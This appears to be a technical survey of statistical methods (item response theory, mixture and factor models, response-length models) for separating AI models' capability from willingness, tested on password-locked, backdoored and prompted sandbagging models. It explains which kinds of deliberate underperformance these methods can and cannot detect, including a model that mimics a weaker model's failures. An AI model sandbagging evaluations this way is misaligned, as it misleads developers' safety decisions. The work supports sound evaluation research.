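# Testing statistical separations of capability and willingness on AI models with known hidden capabilities

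## Why a low score is ambiguous, and what a known answer adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score an AI model, usually by the share it gets right. A low score can mean that the model cannot do the tasks, or that it can but does not when tested. Some statistical models are designed to estimate how much each of these contributes to a score. Researchers can check the estimates by testing the statistical models on AI models in which they have hidden an ability of known size.

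Suppose two language models, A and B, both score 30% on a mathematics benchmark. Model A scores about 30% however anyone prompts it, but model B scores 80% when its prompt contains a particular string of characters, a password. Nobody can tell which model is which from the two scores of 30% alone. The individual answers may not help much either. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models like B to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password is missing, so their wrong answers can look just like those of a weak model.

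This matters most when someone takes a low score as evidence that an ability is absent. AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, before deciding whether to release them. A low score on these tests reassures them, which would be justified for model A but not for model B. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such underestimates could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions, and they compare a laboratory that hides its models' abilities from auditors to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. Underperformance can also be unintentional. The same paper cites a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

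High scores are better evidence about a model's capability than low ones, though not perfect. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question. Asked for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer without adding. But such coincidences rarely last over hundreds of varied *items* (the individual questions or tasks in a benchmark). A low score is weaker evidence because an untried prompt might produce a much better performance, and no finite amount of prompting rules this out.

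### Capability, willingness and propensity

*Capability*, written θ (theta) in formulas, means what a model can do when nothing holds it back. Harding and Sharadin define it more precisely, saying that a model has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they take no position on whether a language model is an agent that tries things in the ordinary sense.

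Greenblatt and colleagues instead define capability through prompts. A model *possesses* a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. Telling a model to translate French like a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. A password counts as a reasonable prompt, because a meaningless string contains no mathematics. Model B therefore possesses the capability but does not *exhibit* it without the password, and the capability is *hidden* from any evaluator who does not know a prompt that brings it out. Harding and Sharadin would object to this definition in some cases, because success under a single prompt may be luck. The two accounts agree on model B, because luck does not explain a rise of fifty points across a whole benchmark.

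*Willingness*, written w in formulas, is a model's tendency to use a capability on a given task. The term doesn't imply that the model has wishes or plans. Model B has low willingness when it isn't given its password, even if nothing inside it resembles a decision to hold back. *Sandbagging* is a narrower term that means deliberate underperformance on an evaluation.

Willingness is one kind of *propensity*, a term for any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, such as caution or risk-seeking. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system able to assign staff to tasks optimally may still assign them badly because of an age or gender bias. Many propensities worsen performance at both extremes. One example in the paper is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are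 $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both miss the best option. Willingness is simpler, at least on a mathematics test, where more of it should never lower the score.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose distinguishing capability from propensity by looking at which changes in the situation change the behaviour. Capability shows in how success varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum. Propensity shows in how behaviour varies with incentives, for instance when the task stays the same but the prompt hints that someone is monitoring the answers.

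Sometimes a model is visibly unwilling, as when it replies "I can't answer that," and an evaluator can count such replies. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a procedure that runs a model twice on the same questions, once with permission to refuse and once with instructions to answer everything, so that refusals and errors come from separate passes. No method this direct works on model B, because it answers every question, and a wrong answer from a model that could have done better looks like any other wrong answer.

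### The two-parameter logistic model

The data contain right and wrong answers, and neither θ nor w. A *latent-variable model* is a statistical model that explains observed answers by quantities that nobody observes directly. A *decomposition* is a latent-variable model that gives separate estimates of capability and willingness. The natural place to start is *item response theory* (IRT), a family of latent-variable models from human testing, which predict success on an item from the test taker's capability and the item's own properties. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the version known as the two-parameter logistic model, and so do Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*:

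P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

P is the probability that the test taker gets the item right. The difficulty b is the level of θ at which that probability is one half. The discrimination a sets how sharply the probability rises as θ passes b, so an item with high discrimination separates test takers just below b from those just above it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark. For each benchmark, their statistical tests rejected a simpler model in which all items share one value of a.

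Capability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. With a = 1, its unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose every item on the mathematics benchmark has b = 0 and a = 1. A model with θ = 0 then gets half the items right, and a model with θ = 1 gets 73%, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. (If a were 2, it would get 88%.) Conversely, a score of 30% corresponds to θ = ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85, and a score of 80% to θ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The password therefore moves model B up the scale by about 2.2 logits.

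This formula has no term for willingness. An analyst who fits it to answers given without the password gets θ = −0.85 for both models, which is right for A but 2.2 logits too low for B. The fitted θ reflects whatever makes a model succeed or fail on the items. On several of the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, a refusal counts as the correct answer, so a high θ mostly means that a model refuses strictly.

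Voudouris and colleagues argue more generally that when an item's difficulty comes only from how many models failed it, IRT gives "a statistical decomposition of observed outcomes, not a measurement of the underlying properties". The estimates also shift when other models join or leave the comparison, although one model's capability can hardly depend on which others took the test. The decomposition they mean is the ordinary split between test takers and items, and separating capability from willingness requires inferring still more from the same answers.

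The simplest way to add willingness is to multiply:

P = w × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here w is the probability that the model uses its capability on an item, and the formula assumes that the model always fails when it doesn't use it. Many pairs of θ and w can now explain a score of 30%. For example, θ = −0.85 with w = 1 gives 0.30, and θ = 1.39 with w = 0.375 gives 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.30. Items of varied difficulty may help an analyst choose between such pairs, provided that θ and w are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely.

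### What a constructed case makes certain

Suppose a decomposition gives w = 0.375 for an ordinary commercial model. We have nothing to compare this estimate with, because nobody has observed that model's willingness. A good fit to the data does not show that the estimate is correct, because the two explanations of the 30% score fit equally well but imply very different capabilities.

Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, which Freiesleben's *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes as the problem of linking theoretical capabilities to their empirical measurements. It affects even plain accuracy scores. Jo and Wilson's *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) argues that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability has assumed a theory of what capability is and how it shows up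 in a test. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of someone without a thermometer who tests a cup of tea with eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five of them respond, so the tea's temperature is recorded as "62.5%". That number rises as the tea gets hotter, but nobody has calibrated it against anything.

Researchers can calibrate their tests against *model organisms*, which are models they have deliberately prompted or trained to show a behaviour, so that they know the true answer. Greenblatt and colleagues built theirs because researchers know of only a few natural cases of a model having an ability that ordinary prompting failed to bring out. Three ways of building model organisms recur in this literature.

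A *prompted sandbagger* is an ordinary model prompted to underperform. The researcher knows the exact instruction and can measure the model's normal score by running it on the same items with an honest prompt. The researcher is less certain how fully the model obeys, and can learn this only from the results.

Researchers make a *password-locked model* by fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) until it shows a capability only when the prompt contains a given string, the password. The model has achieved the score it gets with the password, so its hidden capability is at least that large. The cause of its lower score without the password is also certain, because the password is the only difference between the two runs.

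A *backdoored model* has been trained to change its behaviour when a trigger appears. The evaluator does not know the trigger, but the model's builders do, and they can record its performance with and without the trigger before they hand it over. The evaluator therefore works blind, and the builders' records can be used to check the evaluator's conclusion.

In all these cases the method under test must work without the secret. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that an evaluator who already knows the password does not need *elicitation*, meaning prompting, training or any other intervention intended to bring out a model's full capability. The password is used only afterwards, to check the result.

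A model built to hide a known ability can also be a poor test case. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires that the ability survive the construction, since otherwise the low score reflects a real loss. It also warns that if almost any method can bring the ability out, success is better evidence of a weak model organism than of a strong method. Even a well-made organism doesn't show whether a method that works on it would also work on underperformance that nobody planted.

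### Gap recovered

With two known scores, an estimate of hidden capability gets a mark. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses the terms *topline* for accuracy under the honest prompt or with the password, *suppressed level* for accuracy while the model holds back, and *gap* for the difference between them. The *gap recovered* is the share of that difference which an estimate restores:

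gap recovered = (estimate − suppressed score) / (true score − suppressed score).

Model B scores 30% locked and 80% unlocked. If a method that never saw the password estimates 70%, it has recovered (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.8 of the gap. An estimate of 30% recovers none of it, and an estimate of 90% gives 1.2, which overshoots by as much as 0.8 falls short. The figure depends somewhat on the scale. In logits, with the simple items from before, the same estimate of 70% recovers 0.76.

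Gap recovered can't be calculated for model A, because its gap is zero and the formula would divide by zero. A method that answered "70%" for every model with a score of 30% would recover 0.8 of the gap on B but overstate A by forty points. A fair test therefore needs to include models that really are weak alongside the locked ones, and to measure separately how much the method overstates the weak models.

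### Noticing, estimating and attributing

Discussions of sandbagging often run together three tasks that need different evidence.

*Noticing* means flagging that a model's answers are not what they should be. IRT's *person-fit statistic* does this by measuring how improbable a test taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated capability. A model with θ = −0.85 should pass about 90% of items with b = −3 and about 5% of items with b = 2 (taking a = 1 again). If it fails many of the easy items and passes many of the hard ones, the pattern is suspect even when the total score looks ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use such a statistic to flag models that hold back on only some items. They note that in human testing, cheating or careless answers can produce the same kind of pattern. The statistic does not estimate what the test taker could have scored.

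*Estimating* a hidden ability means producing a figure for it. Elicitation does this by getting the model to show the ability, as when an evaluator trains model B on a few worked solutions and it then scores 75%. Greenblatt and colleagues caution, however, that with ordinary models it is not always clear whether fine-tuning has brought out a hidden ability or restored one that had been lost. A decomposition has to produce the figure from the suppressed answers, without observing the better performance.

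*Attributing* the shortfall means showing that it comes from willingness. Even a correct estimate doesn't show this, because performance can fall below capability for many other reasons, such as the wording of the questions. Jo and Wilson compared standard benchmark questions with rephrased versions on seven openly available models and found that the original wording shifted estimated accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, with errors in both directions. An analyst who attributed such a difference to unwillingness would be wrong about the cause, even if the estimate was sound. Voudouris and colleagues' account suggests that better evidence would be a shortfall that grows or shrinks when the incentives change but the questions stay the same.

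Constructed models let researchers check all three, since they know whether the model holds back, by how much and why. To be correct on the pair used here, a decomposition would have to return a w close to 1 for model A, a clearly lower w for model B, and a θ near 1.39 for model B.

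## When answers alone can separate capability from willingness: theory and simulation

Whether a decomposition can return those values for models A and B depends on how willingness enters its formula. With one natural formula, no amount of data separates willingness from capability. Other formulas can separate them, but each needs an assumption that comes from outside the test answers.

### Adding willingness to capability

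The formula P = w × σ(a(θ − b)) multiplies by willingness. An analyst could instead add willingness to capability:

logit P = a(θ + w − b).

Without w, this is the two-parameter logistic model written in log-odds. Here w is measured in logits and is no longer a probability. It is 0 for a fully willing model and negative for one that holds back. On the earlier benchmark (a = 1 and b = 0 for every item), model B without its password has θ = 1.39 and w = −2.24, which add up to −0.85 and give a score of 30%.

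Raising θ by any number k and lowering w by the same k leaves their sum unchanged, so P doesn't change either, whatever the item's a and b. For example, the pair θ = 1.39, w = −2.24 and the pair θ = −0.85, w = 0 predict the same success rate on every possible question. Unlimited data would therefore determine θ + w exactly but give no information about how it splits between θ and w, so only the sum is identifiable.

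More items, more language models in the comparison, and finer measurement of each answer don't help separate capability from willingness. The simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) include responses recorded as a number between 0 and 1, which vary less than right-or-wrong answers with the same average. These responses give a more precise estimate of P, but P depends only on the sum.

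Ordinary IRT is also indeterminate, since adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves P unchanged. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two-parameter model fixes the order of the language models' capabilities but not their values. This is mostly harmless because analysts choose one zero point and unit for all the language models, much as they choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The split between θ and w, however, is a separate choice for each language model. An analyst could give model A its full −0.85 as capability and model B an extra 2.24 of capability, or the other way round, and the fit would be equally good.

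Software may still return an answer that looks definite. Suppose the analyst uses Bayesian estimation with independent normal priors on θ and w, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data on model B, the estimates are θ = −0.42 and w = −0.42, because these priors divide the sum equally. The posterior standard deviation of θ falls from 1 to about 0.71 and stays there, however many items the analyst adds. This is a useful warning sign, but someone who reads only the point estimates would miss it.

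### Items that depend on willingness to different degrees

The additive formula becomes more useful when some items depend on willingness more than others do:

logit P = a(θ − b) + dw.

The *loading* d sets how strongly willingness affects success on the item. If the ratio d/a is the same for all items, the formula is the additive model in another form. If the ratio differs, the analyst has two equations for the two unknowns, θ and w. Suppose a language model scores 80% on harmless chemistry questions with d = 0 and 30% on hazardous ones with d = 1, and again a = 1 and b = 0. The harmless questions give θ = 1.39 and the hazardous ones give θ + w = −0.85, so w = −2.24.

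The calculation assumes that one capability covers both kinds of chemistry. A language model that never learned hazardous chemistry could get the same two scores as an unwilling model, and the formula would make it look unwilling too. The question difficulties also have to be estimated from models that don't hold back. If nearly every model in the comparison holds back on the hazardous questions, the fit will give those questions a higher difficulty, b, and the calculation won't detect the unwillingness.

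This approach suits *selective* underperformance, where a model holds back on only some categories of item and its answers to the rest show what it can do. Under *uniform* underperformance, where the model holds back on every item, there may be no items with d = 0 to compare against.

Both formulas so far are *compensatory*. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses this term for two abilities when one can make up for a lack of the other, such as recognising a person by face or by voice. Willingness does not obviously work like this, because if a model never uses its capability on a task, having more of that capability won't improve its score.

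### Why exploratory factor models do not settle the question

An analyst who doesn't know which items depend on willingness can fit an *exploratory factor model*, which estimates the loading of every item on two or more unnamed factors. The loadings would identify those items if one factor were capability and the other willingness, but many different sets of loadings fit the same data.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, write the covariances between items that a factor model predicts as ΛΦΛᵀ + E. Λ is the table of loadings, Φ contains the covariances between the factors, and E contains the variance that the factors leave unexplained. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the first term is simply ΛΛᵀ. Any rotation matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so

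(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

The rotated loadings ΛR therefore predict the same covariances. Statisticians call this *rotational indeterminacy*.

For example, let a harmless item load 1 on capability and 0 on willingness, and let a hazardous item load 1 on both. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the harmless item's loadings to (0.71, −0.71) and the hazardous item's to (1.41, 0). The rotated loadings fit the data equally well, but now the hazardous item appears to measure one factor and the harmless item a mixture of two. Most software chooses the rotation that gives the simplest table of loadings, which doesn't guarantee that the resulting factors are capability and willingness.

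Analysts fix the rotation with *anchor items*, whose loadings they restrict in advance. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) uses as many anchor items as latent traits in its simulations, even those with clustered or heavy-tailed traits. When separating capability from willingness, an anchor would be an item already known to be unaffected by willingness, so the analyst again needs the outside knowledge that the exploratory model was meant to replace.

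### A mixture of trying and not trying

The other main approach assumes that a model tries on some items and not on others:

P = πσ(a(θ − b)) + (1 − π)c.

The model tries with probability π, where trying means only that it uses its capability. Otherwise, it succeeds at a fixed rate c. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers has c = 0, and one that picks at random among four options has c = 0.25. When c = 0, this is the earlier multiplicative formula with π in place of w.

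In the mixture formula, π affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. On very easy items σ is close to 1, so the success rate levels off at π + (1 − π)c. In the additive formula, a negative w shifts the whole curve sideways, but success on sufficiently easy items still approaches 1.

Take items with a = 1 and difficulties −2, 0 and 2, in equal numbers, and compare an honest model of modest capability with two much more capable models that hold back in different ways:

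| Difficulty b | Honest model (θ = −0.7) | Fails deliberately half the time (θ = 2, π = 0.5, c = 0) | Shifts itself down by 2.7 logits (θ = 2, w = −2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

All three have nearly the same mean score, so ordinary IRT would give each a θ of about −0.7. When every item has the same discrimination, the estimate of θ depends only on the total score.

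The model that fails half the time passes only 49% of the easy items, yet it passes 25% of the hard ones, four times as many as the honest model. An analyst who knows the item difficulties and that c = 0 can recover both θ and π from these rates. Dividing the success rate on the easy items by the rate on the hard ones cancels π and gives 1.96, and only θ = 2 produces that ratio. On the easy items σ is then 0.98, so π = 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

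With 100 items at each difficulty, the honest model should pass about 79 easy items and the other model about 49, a gap far larger than chance variation. With ten items at each difficulty, the expected counts are about eight and five, and chance often shifts each count by one or two.

The model that shifts itself down matches the honest model exactly, at these three difficulties and all others. No analysis of right and wrong answers can tell them apart, even though its θ is 2 and the honest model's is −0.7. So a decomposition can detect uniform underperformance only when a model fails differently from a weaker model, for example by failing at random. A model that fails on the same items a weaker model would fail leaves no difference to detect, and password-locked models like B come close to doing this.

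An honest model may also have a ceiling below 1, because it sometimes garbles the answer format or because the answer key contains mistakes. The *four-parameter logistic model* from psychometrics allows for such slips, and its curve has the same shape as the mixture's. If a fit gives π = 0.9, the model fails about a tenth of the items it should pass. Unwillingness could be the reason, but the fit gives no evidence for it over the alternatives.

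### Repeated testing

Another option is to test the same model several times, under conditions that change its willingness and nothing else. For condition number k, the additive formula becomes

logit P = a(θ + wₖ − b).

Subtracting one condition from another removes θ and b and leaves the change in willingness, which a single test can't measure. To find θ itself, the analyst also needs at least one condition in which willingness is known, such as one where the model holds nothing back.

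Even without such a condition, repeated testing gives a lower bound on θ. If w is never above 0, θ is at least the highest sum observed. For example, if an evaluator without the password finds a prompt that raises model B from 30% to 50%, the sum rises from −0.85 to 0, so θ is at least 0. This bound is correct but far below the true value of 1.39, and the evaluator can't tell how large the gap is.

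The separation depends on the conditions changing only willingness. A prompt that offers a reward for correct answers may also lead a model to write out more reasoning, and it might do better for that reason alone. The analyst can partly check for this. With equal discriminations, the additive formula predicts that the log-odds rise by the same amount on every item, while the mixture with c = 0 predicts that success rates rise by the same factor on every item. If the gains appear only on long calculations, neither prediction holds, and extra reasoning becomes a more likely explanation. But extra reasoning could also raise the log-odds evenly, so passing the check doesn't prove that only willingness changed.

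Repetition can help even when the conditions stay the same. The mixture formula assumes that whether the model tries is determined independently for each item, but a model might instead try throughout one session and not at all in the next. The model with θ = 2 would then score about 79% in some sessions and 0% in others. This looks very different from a steady 39%, even though the average is the same.

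### Scores below chance

Multiple-choice tests offer one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. A model that picks at random among four options gets 25% right on average. A model that scores far below that is probably recognising correct answers and avoiding them.

On 100 four-option questions, random guessing gives ten or fewer correct answers about once in 7,000 attempts. A score of 10% also puts a lower bound on capability. Suppose the model avoids the right answer on a share s of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its score is then 0.25 × (1 − s), which equals 0.10 when s = 0.6. With full effort, it would get those 60% right and a quarter of the other 40%, for a score of 70%.

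An honest model can also score below chance if the wrong options reflect common misconceptions that it shares, so the inference is safest on questions without tempting wrong answers. A score at or above chance does not show that a model is trying its best. A model that aims for 30%, as model B does without its password, never produces a below-chance score. Open-ended questions have no useful chance level.

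### Response time and length

A test can record more than whether each answer is right or wrong. Psychologists have long measured how quickly people respond. A similar measure for language models is the length of their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses correctness and chain-of-thought length together. The probability of success follows a curve much like the logistic one, P = Φ(aθ + b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a larger b now means an easier item. The logarithm of the chain's length is normally distributed with mean ω − φτ, where ω is the amount of reasoning the item usually takes, τ is the language model's "speed" (a slower model writes more), and φ is the item's sensitivity to speed. The analyst estimates the correlation ρ between ability and speed from the data.

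Xu and colleagues prove that the item parameters and ρ are identifiable under mild conditions. At least two items must depend on ability and at least two on speed. For each trait, the items' sensitivities must have a positive sum, which determines which direction counts as "more". The proof also assumes that ability and speed are normally distributed with variance 1. Speed avoids the additive formula's problem because it is estimated from its own data, the lengths, whereas θ and w both had to be estimated from the same right and wrong answers.

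Length also makes the estimate of ability somewhat more precise. In their formula for precision (the inverse of the estimate's variance), the correlation ρ contributes 1 / (1 − ρ²), and each item adds its own amount. With ρ = −0.8, the value in their simulations, the correlation term is 2.8, compared with 1 for no correlation. A typical simulated item, with a = 0.75, adds at most 0.36, so the lengths add about as much precision as five well-chosen items. This helps on a short test but hardly matters on a benchmark of 500 items. In their simulations, with 50 items and 100 to 500 language models, the joint model estimated ability more accurately than ordinary IRT at every sample size.

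None of these quantities is willingness, and for a model that holds back, the length signal could make the estimate of θ worse. Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 openly available language models on four mathematics benchmarks and found that the more capable ones wrote longer chains of thought. A strong model that imitates a weak one may therefore also write short chains. The lengths would then be consistent with its wrong answers, and the joint model would give an estimate of θ that is too low, with less uncertainty. Length can reveal willingness only if we know in advance how holding back changes it.

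The closest thing to a full decomposition of this kind comes from personality testing, where job applicants have reason to exaggerate their good qualities. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, assume that each answer comes from one of three strategies. Applicants may answer honestly, adjust an honest answer towards what the employer wants, or ignore their own personality and choose a desirable answer. They can switch strategy from item to item, and each strategy has its own distribution of response times. A separate parameter describes each person's tendency to fake.

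To test the method, Seitz and Ulitzsch simulated 500 people answering 30 items, repeated this 50 times, and tried to recover the values they had put in. The estimation *converged* (settled on a stable answer) in 98% of the repetitions with response times, but only 74% without them. When it converged, the full model recovered most parameters with negligible bias.

It was much less successful at classifying single answers. It assigned 63.3% of them to the correct strategy with response times and 58.5% without. Almost half of the answers came from the honest strategy in the real data that Seitz and Ulitzsch used to choose realistic values for the simulation, so labelling every answer honest would probably have been right about half the time. They advise looking at general trends for a person or an item and treating single classifications with caution. The simpler models, which ignored response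 times or switches between strategies, recovered the personality trait scores not much worse than the full model but estimated the degree of faking clearly less well. If language models behaved similarly, the estimate of θ might be usable even when the evidence about individual items is weak.

Seitz and Ulitzsch also applied the model to 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany. The median response time was 5.9 seconds for honest answers, 4.7 seconds for pure faking and 6.5 seconds for adjusted answers, in which the applicant first thinks of an honest answer and then improves it. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether faking is faster or slower than honesty, and these results suggest that it depends on how a person fakes. A rule that treats fast answers as fake would miss the adjusted ones.

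The model needs more than the applicants' answers to identify their strategies. Before fitting it, the researchers used ratings from 74 other people of how desirable each possible answer would be for a police applicant. These ratings define what faking looks like on each item. An evaluator of language models would need comparable knowledge, for example of which wrong answers a model gives when it could have given the right one. Response times must also differ between strategies, and Seitz and Ulitzsch expect the benefit of including them to shrink with that difference. Response time and length would not help with a language model that takes equally long and writes equally much whether or not it tries.

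### Few models and many items

So far we have assumed that the difficulties and discriminations are known exactly. In practice, an analyst estimates them from the answers of other language models, and there are usually far fewer models than people in a human testing programme.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three common IRT models. They then applied four estimation methods to these answers and compared the estimates of model rankings, predicted scores and item properties with the known values. Two of the methods were classical (marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo) and two were built for large datasets (variational inference and a neural network). The study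 covered 18,000 simulated conditions.

The classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could handle them, but could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed. Neither kind of method may therefore work well for a large benchmark and a small set of models.

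The simulations of Qu and colleagues help explain why. Adding items to a benchmark improved the estimates of each language model's capability but did little for the estimates of the item parameters. Adding language models improved those. Each new item brings its own unknown a and b, and the only evidence about them is one answer from each language model. On real data from 2,211 language models, a standard program for marginal maximum likelihood failed to converge on four of six benchmarks, all with more than 1,000 items. In the simulations, a popular variational program was clearly less accurate than the alternatives. Qu and colleagues were promoting their own faster method and ran the variational program mostly on its default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. But the defaults are used in practice. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits safety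 benchmarks with the same program and largely the same settings.

In an extreme case of limited evidence, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a neural estimator to 41,871 items but only 12 language models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so tens of thousands of items must share a pattern with another item, and the answers cannot distinguish items that share one. Small sets of models also produce many items that every model above some θ passes and every model below it fails. The best-fitting discrimination for such an item is infinite, so any finite estimate comes from the analyst's prior or from the point at which the program stopped.

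*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, also with 12 language models. It removed each model in turn, re-estimated item difficulties from the remaining 11, and found average correlations of at least 0.97 with the original estimates on every benchmark. Difficulty estimates can evidently be quite stable even with a small set of models. But each new estimate uses 11 of the original 12 models, so this check would not reveal an error common to all of them. If all 12 models held back on the same items, those items would look difficult in every estimate.

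Skewed or clustered capabilities cause a related problem. Suppose half of the language models have θ near −2 and the other half have θ near 2. With a discrimination of 3, nearly all the weak models fail items with b = −0.5 and b = 0.5, and nearly all the strong ones pass both. The data then contain little information about which item is harder, and an estimator based on a smooth bell curve of capabilities may rely on that assumption instead. Clusters like this are likely on public leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are modified versions of a small number of base models, so a list of thousands may contain far fewer independent models.

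These errors carry over into any decomposition that uses the same items. With the mixture formula, the analyst infers unwillingness from failures on items that should be easy. If the item difficulties are wrong, an honest model may seem to fail too many easy items, or a model that holds back may seem to have an ordinary profile. Jiang and colleagues tested IRT models that had no term for willingness. A decomposition adds one, so it has to estimate at least one more number for each language model from the same answers.

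### What parameter recovery shows

Seitz and Ulitzsch's simulations are a *parameter-recovery study*. Researchers choose true values, use them in a formula to generate artificial answers, fit the same formula to those answers and compare the estimates with the true values. Good recovery shows that the estimation method works for that number of test takers and items if the formula is true. A method that recovers the values poorly even when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to do better on real data.

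But the formula is true in these studies only because the researchers generated the data from it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* states this assumption, and Seitz and Ulitzsch acknowledge that their full model could be expected to outperform the simpler ones on data that it had generated. Convergence doesn't show that a model is correct either. In Seitz and Ulitzsch's study, a model with no separate strategies converged in all 50 repetitions, although it was wrong about how the data arose and gave biased estimates.

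*Microstate Response Model* (2026) describes a more demanding test, with 4,096 simulated students and 128 items. The test generates answers from five formulas and measures how accurate the estimates are when the analyst doesn't know which formula produced the data. Anyone proposing a decomposition for language models could do the same, for instance by generating answers from a model that shifts itself down and then fitting the mixture formula.

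In the example with three difficulties, the shifted model has θ = 2, but its answers follow the honest curve exactly. With enough data, the mixture fit in that test would therefore give θ = −0.7 and π = 1, which describes a weak model that always tries. The capability estimate would be 2.7 logits too low, even though the fit would be perfect and the error bars tiny. A recovery study using data from the mixture formula would not have revealed this error.

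Testing more formulas would catch more mistakes of this kind, but researchers can only simulate the ways of holding back that they have thought of. They have to study real language models to learn which of those ways the models follow.

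## Prompted models: tests with an instructed level of holding back

The simplest way to make a language model hold back is to tell it to in the system prompt, the text it receives before any question. Two studies from 2026 used such prompts to test statistical models on real language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible and tried to detect the change from the models' answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told models how strongly to favour one kind of choice and tried to recover that level from the models' choices.

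### Maximum caution on a benchmark that rewards refusal

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a refusal generally counts as the correct answer. Their system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. They wrote the prompt in three framings, each with three scopes. The framings were a plain instruction, one with a persona and one with an incentive. The uniform version applied to every item, the targeted version only to the category of harm in which the model normally scored worst, and the triggered version only when a certain phrase appeared.

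The prompt raised the models' scores, although the study calls this sandbagging. A more cautious model refuses more and so gets a higher θ. With the uniform prompts, the estimated θ rose by a median of 1.69 logits, and by 3.94 in one case. Under the estimation's assumption that θ follows a standard normal distribution across models, a rise of 1.69 would take a model from the median to about the 95th percentile.

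The prompts therefore changed the model's willingness to help with harmful requests. A HarmBench score doesn't show how much help the model could have given. The experiment resembles the case where a model behaves more safely in tests than in ordinary use, unlike the case of model B, which hides a skill and so scores lower. It tests whether an auditor can notice a change in willingness, but not whether anyone can estimate a hidden capability.

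### The person-fit statistic l_z

The auditor in this experiment knew the difficulty and discrimination of each item and saw the model's answers. The auditor had no earlier results for that model and did not know which runs used the cautious prompt. To look for odd patterns, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic called l_z. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\* for Identifying Effortful Respondents* explains how it works for the two-parameter model:

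l_z = Σ g(u − P) / √(Σ g²P(1 − P)), where g = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The sums run over all items. P is the fitted model's predicted probability of success on an item, and u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight g equals a(θ − b), so it is positive for items the test taker should probably pass and negative for items it should probably fail. Failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers l_z. The denominator is the standard deviation the numerator would have if the fitted model were true.

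Suppose a test has six items with a = 1, two each at difficulties −2, 0 and 2. A model that passes any three of them scores 50% and gets θ = 0, but its l_z depends on which three it passes. l_z is 0.7 if the model passes both easy items and one middle item, −2.4 if it passes one item at each difficulty, and −5.4 if it passes one middle item and both hard ones.

The same calculation separates two simulated models from the previous section, both with θ = 2 and a score of 39%. With 100 items at each difficulty, the model that deliberately fails half the time gets an l_z of about −10.6. The model that answers as if its ability were 2.7 logits lower gets about 0 on average, as an honest model would.

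*Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* shows that l_z is by construction most sensitive to random answering and less sensitive to patterns such as *straightlining*, where someone gives the same response throughout. Refusing everything is a kind of straightlining. On HarmBench it produces a nearly perfect score with no surprising failures, so l_z can't detect it.

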